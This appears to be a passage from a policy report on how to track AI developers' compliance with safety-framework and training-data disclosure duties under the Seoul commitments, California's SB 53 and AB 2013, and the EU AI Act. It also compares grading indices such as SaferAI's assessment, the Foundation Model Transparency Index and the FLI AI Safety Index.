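By December 2025, METR's list had the same 12 publishers and the same six non-publishers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also counted 12 companies, which is 60% of the 20 signatories. Dividing by the original 16 signatories would give 75%, but this would be correct only if all 12 publishers had signed at the summit.

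The 60% figure depends on a few decisions about borderline documents. IBM had summarized its existing practices for governing AI but had no framework for managing severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting both companies would raise the total to 14, or 70%.

METR's decision to leave them out is reasonable, since the pledge specifies severe risks, but the same reasoning could justify excluding some companies that METR includes. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the frameworks from Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. METR also found that only nine of the 12 frameworks define capability thresholds, the points at which a model is dangerous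 enough to need stronger safeguards. The Midas Project describes the pledge as a promise of "red line" policies, and someone who took that literally might count only those nine.

| Rule for counting a framework | Companies | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It must define capability thresholds (December 2025) | 9 | 45% |
| It must be final, not a draft (March 2025) | 11 | 55% |
| METR's rule (March and December 2025) | 12 | 60% |
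| METR's rule, plus IBM's summary and Samsung's framework (December 2025) | 14 | 70% |

The count of 11 in the second row excludes xAI, whose framework METR listed as a draft in March 2025. By December, METR no longer listed it as a draft.

More searching would not narrow this range, because everyone is looking at the same documents. METR's 60% seems the best single figure to publish. The threshold rule tests content, which belongs with grading, and IBM's summary isn't an attempt at what the company promised. But an operator who publishes 60% should also publish the counting rule and name the borderline companies, so that readers can recalculate the figure.

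### Who has published since the deadline

Most of the frameworks appeared in a short period. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were nine more (METR, 2025), and the total stayed at 12 for the rest of the year.

The pledge does not explain every framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The timing of the nine later ones suggests that the deadline mattered, but also that companies that missed it felt little pressure to catch up, as might be expected with a pledge that carries no penalties.

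In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed Mistral AI and Z.ai as having no published framework, based on evidence up to 3 June. Its index doesn't cover 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax or the Technology Innovation Institute. An operator who hasn't checked those four since December 2025 should change their status from "not found" to unknown. Under METR's rule, 12 companies then count as having published a framework, four have no acceptable framework (Mistral AI, Z.ai, IBM and Samsung) and four are unknown. The compliance rate formula gives a range of 60% to 80%, or 70% to 90% if the documents from IBM and Samsung are accepted.

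Mistral AI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its failure to publish a framework breaks its Seoul pledge but isn't evidence of a breach in Europe, because the Code doesn't always require publication.

Counting only signatories also leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign in Seoul, so their lack of a framework doesn't affect the 60%. The Future of Life Institute's index includes non-signatories, and five of its nine companies (56%) have published a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did sign a set of Chinese safety commitments drawn up by a research institute under the industry ministry. The Future of Life Institute doesn't count these commitments as a framework, which seems right because a pledge shared by many companies can't describe how any one of them tests its models.

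### Frameworks published for SB 53

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not list the companies, and estimates of who is covered vary. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to exceed it soon. The United States Studies Centre counted three models.

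Brookings estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including Microsoft, but also wrote that no current model meets the threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, because only a company that has begun to train such a model is a frontier developer under SB 53. The other two estimates also contradict the claim that no model qualifies. Brookings may have counted companies mainly by revenue.

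The table below therefore covers seven companies that a tracker would want to check for a framework, though some may not be legally required to publish one. It separates what was public on the day the law took effect from what came later.

| Company | Framework public on 1 January 2026 | Later publication | What the dates establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, announced 19 December 2025 | Updated March 2026 | Published for SB 53 before the law took effect |
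| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | New version, effective 30 June 2026 | Published for SB 53 before the law took effect |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Older document at first; a document for SB 53 after 147 days |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Older document at first, then an update |
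| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Older document at first, then an update under a new title |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, public by March 2025 | Not established | Older document; coverage unknown |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, public by March 2025 | Not established | Older document; coverage unknown |

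Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed 11 days later. All seven companies had some kind of safety framework on their websites when the duty to publish one began, and at least two had written theirs to comply with the law.

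As far as the table shows, five companies were relying on older documents that day. They may still have complied with SB 53, which lists the topics a framework must address but doesn't require a new document, a particular title or a mention of the law. A framework from 2025 could satisfy the duty if it covered those topics.

OpenAI's dates are the easiest to misread. Its Preparedness Framework was public throughout, but the company published a document for the law almost five months after the duty began, which looks like a late filing. OpenAI (2026) says the new document applies relevant parts of the older approach to specific legal obligations. An operator should record both dates and let someone who has compared the older policy with the statute judge whether it covers the ten topics.

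The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't name SB 53, although a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement about the law. Under the framework, a later version of a model counts as a "substantial modification" that needs a further assessment if it has either meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they make this kind of decision, so Google may have written the test with the law in mind.

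Meta wrote its older framework in line with the Seoul commitments, which shows that a document written for a voluntary pledge can still be in use when a legal duty takes effect. The evidence on Microsoft and Amazon shows only that each had a framework before 2026 and that outsiders can't easily confirm that SB 53 applies to either company.

### Duplicates, drafts and portals

A company can have both a legally required framework and a voluntary one. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The Future of Life Institute reports that the compliance framework covers cyber offence but the capability thresholds in the voluntary policy do not. A tracker operator who read only the better-known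 voluntary policy would therefore record a gap that the compliance framework doesn't have. The tracker needs a separate row for each document and a note of which one the company has designated for SB 53.

Titles don't reliably identify a company's current framework. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a "Frontier Governance Framework". Meta describes its current document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as the second iteration of what used to be called the Frontier AI Framework. Someone searching for the old title could find version 1.1 and think it was current, or find both documents and count Meta twice.

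Even a careful search can miss a document. The Future of Life Institute applied the same search rules to all nine companies and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Its list of safety frameworks includes xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework but omits the December version, in which xAI states that it complies with the California act. For OpenAI, it includes only the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the cut-off. The omissions may not have mattered much to the institute, which was grading risk management rather than checking compliance with SB 53, but an operator who copied the list into a compliance tracker would get two rows wrong.

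A link to an old framework may also keep working after the company has published a new one. xAI posted its June 2026 framework at a different web address from the December one. The June framework refers to the EU's Code of Practice and doesn't name California's SB 53. It may still be xAI's framework for SB 53, since the law doesn't require a company to name it in the framework, but the operator can no longer rely on xAI's own statement as evidence.

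For a framework still marked "draft", "partly met" would be a safer entry than "met" under SB 53. The law requires a developer to implement its framework and comply with it, as well as publish it, and it is unclear from a draft whether the company considers itself bound. METR could reasonably include xAI's draft in its March 2025 list, because the Seoul pledge was voluntary and the draft showed what the company had in mind.

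Publication dates can be misleading when a company edits a page in place. A Google post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) is dated 22 September 2025 and describes the third iteration of the framework as published "today". According to a note on the page, Google updated the post on 17 April 2026, the day version 3.1 came out. Software that reads only the first date would file the April 2026 text under September 2025. Google's separate dated list of versions is better evidence.

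Some documents are public but hard to save. Anthropic put its compliance framework on a trust portal, a type of site that companies often use to share security documents with customers. Anyone could read it, but in early January 2026 a reader found no easy way to download the file or copy its text. The reader eventually got a PDF by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model, to find it in the page's network traffic. The framework still counts as published, because the law requires it to be conspicuous on the website but doesn't require it to be easy to download. But an operator who can save only pictures of the pages will struggle to compare versions. A portal that made visitors log in or sign a confidentiality agreement would be a more serious problem, because the document would hardly be conspicuous.

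Automatic archiving can fail even on an open page. Text copies of METR's 2025 lists show the word "Published" without a date, so they can't be used to check which frameworks met the February deadline. A more recent copy of the list, METR's *Published company policies*, contains nine versions of Anthropic's policy and nothing from any other company, presumably because the live page loads the rest only when a visitor selects a company. Anyone counting from that copy would find one publisher instead of 12, so operators should compare each copy with the live page as soon as they save it.

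## Checking training-data summaries against the EU and California requirements

Trackers disagree about which documents count as safety frameworks, but there is less room for such disputes about the EU's training-data summaries because providers must fill in an official form. The Commission published the form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began. Outsiders can grade a summary field by field, and a research group in Dublin has now graded 64 this way.

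### What the template requires

The template is six pages long. Under general information, the provider lists the types of training content, such as text or video, and gives the amount of each as a broad range. The list of data sources covers public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data (data that AI models generated). The provider must also explain how it removed illegal content and dealt with legal limits on text and data mining.

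Providers can describe some sources more generally than others, because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. According to its *General FAQ*, providers must list all large public datasets and describe the private ones. For user data, they must give the types of data and the products it came from, but no personal information.

The rules are most specific on web scraping. Providers must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the collection period, describe the content, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For example, a large company that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, while a small one would have to list 1,000. A website's owner could search the list for their own domain but wouldn't learn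 which pages the company used.

The provider must display the summary clearly on its official website and include it wherever it distributes the model. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes the summary. A tracker therefore needs a second due date for models still in training.

Several models can share one summary if its content would be identical for all of them, so if no summary has a particular model's name in its title, that is weak evidence of a breach. A firm that modifies another company's model, and so becomes the provider of the new version, has to describe only the data it used for the modification.

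### How five summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 questions to measure the quality of these documents. The study was presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Each question tests one of six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility (whether people can find and use the document) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it) make up a usefulness score.

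An assessor gives each answer a mark of 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable. Each question also has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on its importance. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, from the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, gives the final score as a percentage of the maximum:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

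Questions that don't apply to a model are left out of both sums. With two questions weighted 25 and 1, a summary that answered only the first would score 96%, and one that answered only the second would score 4%. The minimum score is 95% for an A+, 90% for an A, 80% for a B+, 75% for a B, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C, 40% for a D+ and 25% for a D. Anything lower is an F.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They then used an index of open-source models to find four summaries and a Microsoft file that looked like one.

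| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (four models) | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90%, A | 97.14%, A+ | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97%, B+ | 94.74%, A | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50%, B+ | 86.01%, B+ | A missing field on synthetic data; a web page that is hard to save |
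| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02%, B+ | 71.11%, C+ | Details of public datasets left to other documents |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30%, D | 24.54%, F | Missing sections and irrelevant answers |

The Swiss team filled in every field and marked the ones that didn't apply. Microsoft left out most of the section on user data. It answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

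Microsoft called its file for Phi-4 a "Data Summary", and Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company meant it as the legally required document. It may not have, because Microsoft announced Phi-4 in December 2024, which puts it under the 2027 deadline for older models. A compliance tracker should therefore mark Phi-4 "not yet due" despite its F grade.

The scores are reported to two decimal places but are less exact than that. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but Bielik's published usefulness score is 71% (a C+), while a plain average of its six section scores would be 83% (a B+). The formula above probably explains the gap, because it gives more influence to sections with heavily weighted questions, and Bielik scored only 51% on scraped data. One researcher did the marking and another checked it, so the study didn't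 test whether two people marking separately would agree.

A summary can also score low and still satisfy the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that go beyond the minimum. That choice reflects a preference for more disclosure. Mozilla, where Gahntz leads AI policy work, funded the study, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) describes working with Mozilla on what a meaningful template would contain. The questions and weights are public, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the grades.

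A high score doesn't prove that a summary is accurate either. Correctness is one of the criteria, but the assessors assume that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* why outsiders could hardly do more. A model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a text from the model doesn't prove that the developer left it out of the training data. Checking that a list of sources is complete is even harder, because the investigator doesn't know which unlisted material to test for.

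### Summaries from OpenAI, Google and other leading developers

In the first months of the duty, leading developers described their training data in a few sentences within other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces the passages from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. OpenAI's is one sentence in the system card for GPT-5, which came out five days after the duty began. It mentions public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. In January 2026 the Commission questioned whether such vague disclosures complied with the Act, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

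Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were working on understanding the requirements, as Blankvoort and colleagues report, while Mistral didn't respond. This excuse has some basis, since MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* describes uncertainty about the scope of the top-10% rule, but it is weak because the form had been public for about six months and small teams had already completed it.

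Critics suspect other motives. In March 2026, when OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Open Future suggested that they might be waiting for a competitor to publish first, and that they might also not want to reveal that they all train on much the same material: everything publicly available.

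The timing of later publications fits the first explanation. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the Dublin group had found 39 summaries (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The six companies that had published nothing in January each had at least two summaries by then.

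| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ or C | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C+ or C | C | 0 |
| Microsoft | 20 | C+ to D | C to F | 1 |

The March finding about publication is therefore out of date, but the new summaries are far weaker than the Swiss one. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and nobody can use Anthropic's summary to check the allegation. On that evidence, a tracker operator should enter "partly met" for a large developer that scraped the web, even if it published its summary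 on time.

Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Each version covers a different period, so readers can't work out which pages the model learned from. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question. In its section on illegal content, xAI didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

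The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Google, Anthropic and Mistral each had a dedicated page, but the researchers found these more or less by accident. An operator who searches only system cards would wrongly record "not found" for all four companies. Comparing results with a second collection would help, such as the dataset Maynard describes compiling in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

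The list of models without summaries grew from 20 in August to 46 in December, but compliance didn't necessarily get worse. Companies released more models, and the researchers may also have become stricter. In August, OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers were unsure whether Sol needed its own. If Sol was built on Luna, one summary might have been enough. The researchers said they would aim to treat such models as separate in future.

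Dividing the 80 summaries by the total of 126 would also give a misleading compliance rate of 63%. A quarter of the 80 are Microsoft's, including several that aren't due until 2027, such as the one for Phi-2, a model from 2023. One summary can cover a whole family of models, as Google's do. The list of missing summaries is preliminary and incomplete. In August the researchers named Alibaba and Baidu among the Chinese companies that had recently released models without a summary, but neither appears on the December tracker. Some of the other companies they named, including DeepSeek and Tencent, had published summaries by then.

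As of 2 December, two weeks after its release, GPT-6.2 was also on neither the tracker's list of summaries found nor its list of those missing, so the tracker doesn't show whether OpenAI has published a summary for it. Readers have to search OpenAI's help pages to find out.

The AI Office has started to pursue missing summaries. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's AI enforcers had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or answered earlier informal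 questions. She didn't name the companies, so a dashboard operator can't add the requests to individual companies' rows.

### California's AB 2013

California enacted its own training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024. It required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026. The law overlaps with the EU duty, but a document written for one may not satisfy the other.

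| | EU training-data summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems or services |
| Format | Mandatory template | High-level summary with no official template |
| Web sources | Crawler names and the top domains | A description of sources |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect limits on text and data mining | Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
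| Older products | Due by 2 August 2027 for models from before 2 August 2025 | Due by 1 January 2026 for systems released since 1 January 2022 |
| Enforcement | AI Office, with fines | No dedicated agency or penalty |

For a system built on a 2024 model, the deadline for the developer's California documentation has passed, but the provider's EU summary isn't due for another eight months.

AB 2013 addresses copyright more directly, but the disclosures it requires may be of little use to individual creators. A developer can comply by disclosing that its datasets contain copyrighted works, without saying whose. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok model trained on one of their drawings. The documentation might list a dataset's source and collection period, but AB 2013 doesn't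 expressly require a searchable list of works. To find out, the illustrator would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a document and be told whether it is in the dataset. Neither law provides this. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects more broadly that the practices and reasoning behind datasets also stay hidden.

AB 2013 has no dedicated penalty, but xAI sued California over the law in 2025, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The judge's refusal concerns only temporary relief, so an operator should treat the duty as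 in force and its constitutionality as undecided.

### Why small open projects score better

Of the 64 summaries the AI Accountability Lab has graded, 13 received a B+ or better for transparency. These came from smaller companies, open-model projects and Poland's digital ministry, and none came from the seven developers in the table above. This pattern has continued since the original study, even though the largest companies now publish summaries. In that study, it could have resulted from how the researchers searched, because they turned to an index of open-source models after finding nothing from the largest companies.

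This is partly because small projects often have less to disclose. A team that trains on public datasets can list them without revealing a secret or paying anyone to trace old purchases. SpeakLeash built Bielik on a Mistral model, so it had to describe only the data it added. Smaller companies can also publish a much shorter list of domains. A large developer that competes on its data, or faces lawsuits over it, probably has more to lose from exact disclosure.

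Company size doesn't fully explain these results. Nvidia received a B for the transparency of its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 summary, and Adobe a B+ for the usefulness of its Firefly summary. Midjourney, which is much smaller than either, received a D and a D+. Bria AI has two of the best-graded summaries, but its summary for a newer model, FIBO 1.5, is listed as missing. A company that releases many models also has more chances to miss a summary, so counts of missing summaries make Google look worse than a project with a single model.

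The small teams' results show that the form is usable. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small groups can complete it, well-funded laboratories should be able to as well. This argument is convincing for fields such as crawler names, which any company that runs crawlers must know, but less so for the full record of sources, which may be far more complicated at a company that has bought, scraped and generated data for years.

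A good grade doesn't establish that a project obtained its data lawfully or that its model is safe. It also may not mean that the project disclosed more than a competitor with a worse grade. Microsoft's file for Phi-4 scored 71% for transparency on the general information that every provider must give, slightly more than Bria's 70%. Bria's overall lead came entirely from the sections on data sources and processing, where it scored 100% throughout. Bria had trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little disclosure. Microsoft scored zero on scraped data and user data because it didn't give the required answers.

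## Grading the content of safety frameworks and disclosures

Safety frameworks have no official template like the EU's for training-data summaries, so anyone who wants to grade their contents has to write the criteria first. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was an early attempt, with seven criteria graded from A to F. Only four companies had published a framework by then, and the paper didn't include any grades. Several groups have since graded real frameworks, but their results often differ because they use different criteria, and none has used exactly the requirements in SB 53.

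### The 65-criteria assessment of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries with long experience of managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

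- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements show that a model is approaching the limit.
- Risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that these work.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

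Graders use only the text of the framework as evidence. They don't count system cards or research papers, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a card may describe something the company did once. Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower mark than "we will".

Stelling and colleagues then combine the marks in stages. Meta, for example, got 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, 10% for linking them to probabilities and 0% for a fully numerical limit, which average 28%. It got 0% for explaining how it had set its limits, which reduced its score for risk tolerance to 22%. It got 29% for turning those limits into working thresholds. Risk tolerance counts for 35% of the risk analysis score and thresholds for 65%, so Meta's score for risk analysis is 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29, or about 27%.

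| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
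| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that has copied the best answer to each question from its competitors. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made. But even this company would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry has good methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

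Nine of the 12 companies' safety frameworks scored zero for having a process to find risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company scored above 22% on defining how much risk it accepts. Google DeepMind, for instance, writes of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Safeguards against losing control of a model had a median score of 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Companies did much better at setting out how they decide whether to release a model, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

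Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that two thirds of a framework is missing. They also grade whether a commitment is present and can't tell whether it is good. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it.

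One researcher gave the first marks in three of the groups, and a second did so for governance. Two others then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This should make the marks consistent across companies. But as with the grades for training-data summaries, the process didn't test whether two people scoring separately would agree. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks, so readers can challenge any of them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. G42 may therefore have known better than its competitors what these graders look for, though this doesn't prove bias.

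The main problem with using these scores to track compliance with SB 53 is that three of them don't measure the document the company wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the graders considered more comprehensive than the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53. xAI's score is based on the August 2025 version of its framework, not the December version that mentions SB 53. OpenAI published its framework for the law after the assessment.

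### How weights can reverse a ranking

Meta beats Google DeepMind by one point in this assessment, and the order depends on the weights. With four equal weights, the unrounded averages are:

Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5

Suppose a grader thinks that safeguards matter most, and gives risk treatment 40% and the other three groups 20% each:

Meta: 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0

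Google DeepMind: 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.8

Google DeepMind is now ahead, although neither company has changed its framework. The order reverses once risk treatment counts for more than about 32% and the other groups share the rest equally. Both weightings are defensible. Choosing equal weights is also a value judgment, because it treats governance as exactly as important as safeguards.

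Some rankings don't depend on the weights. Anthropic scores higher than Cohere in all four groups, so no set of positive weights could put Cohere ahead. Two companies can swap places only if each leads in at least one group, as with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are a point apart at the top. Anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish the group scores and say which positions would change under other reasonable weights.

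### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index looks more broadly at how much developers disclose about their models and business. (A foundation model is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model.) Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have published it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Of these questions, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

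The index has no explicit weights, but topics with more indicators count for more in the total score. Nine indicators cover computing power and its environmental impact and only five cover the model's risks, so a company can gain more points for disclosures about computing than for disclosures about risk.

Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of them. This is a good result, since they would have agreed about 52% of the time if each had awarded points at random to 40% of the combinations. They settled their disagreements by discussion and sent each company its draft score. After companies had a chance to correct or add to the record, the average score rose by almost 10 points. This large increase means that the index partly measures a company's willingness to take part.

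IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, so it is hard to know whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

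The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The index changed too much over those years for these scores to show that openness rose and then fell.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
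| Source of the evidence | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports from all 14 companies | Reports from 7 companies; researchers' search for 6 |

The questions stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the companies began to write their own reports and could include facts they had never published. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the improvement was therefore real, but it happened because the researchers asked for the information.

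The questions also became harder in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however general, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell to 30%, from 74% the year before.

Roughly half of the 17-point fall came from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which had not been scored before. They scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

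Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta submitted a report in both years and lost 29 points, although the harder questions may explain some of that. Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret because the company stopped submitting reports. Separating these causes would require regrading the 2024 disclosures with the 2025 questions. The nine unchanged indicators are too few to show a trend by themselves. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so there is only one year of scores under the new questions.

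### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert opinion. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven volunteers reviewed evidence on nine companies and gave letter grades with short justifications. The reviewers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The index's 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing a catastrophe from much more capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

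The reviewers use public documents and a voluntary company survey. The survey can reveal facts that aren't public, but it makes editions harder to compare. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. A company's grade could rise in such an edition because it described its practices for the first time, even if the practices themselves weren't new.

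| Company | Overall grade | Score (an A is 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
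| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letters. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score 0.27 lower than OpenAI's. A dashboard that shows only letters could exaggerate OpenAI's fall and would hide the gap between the two companies.

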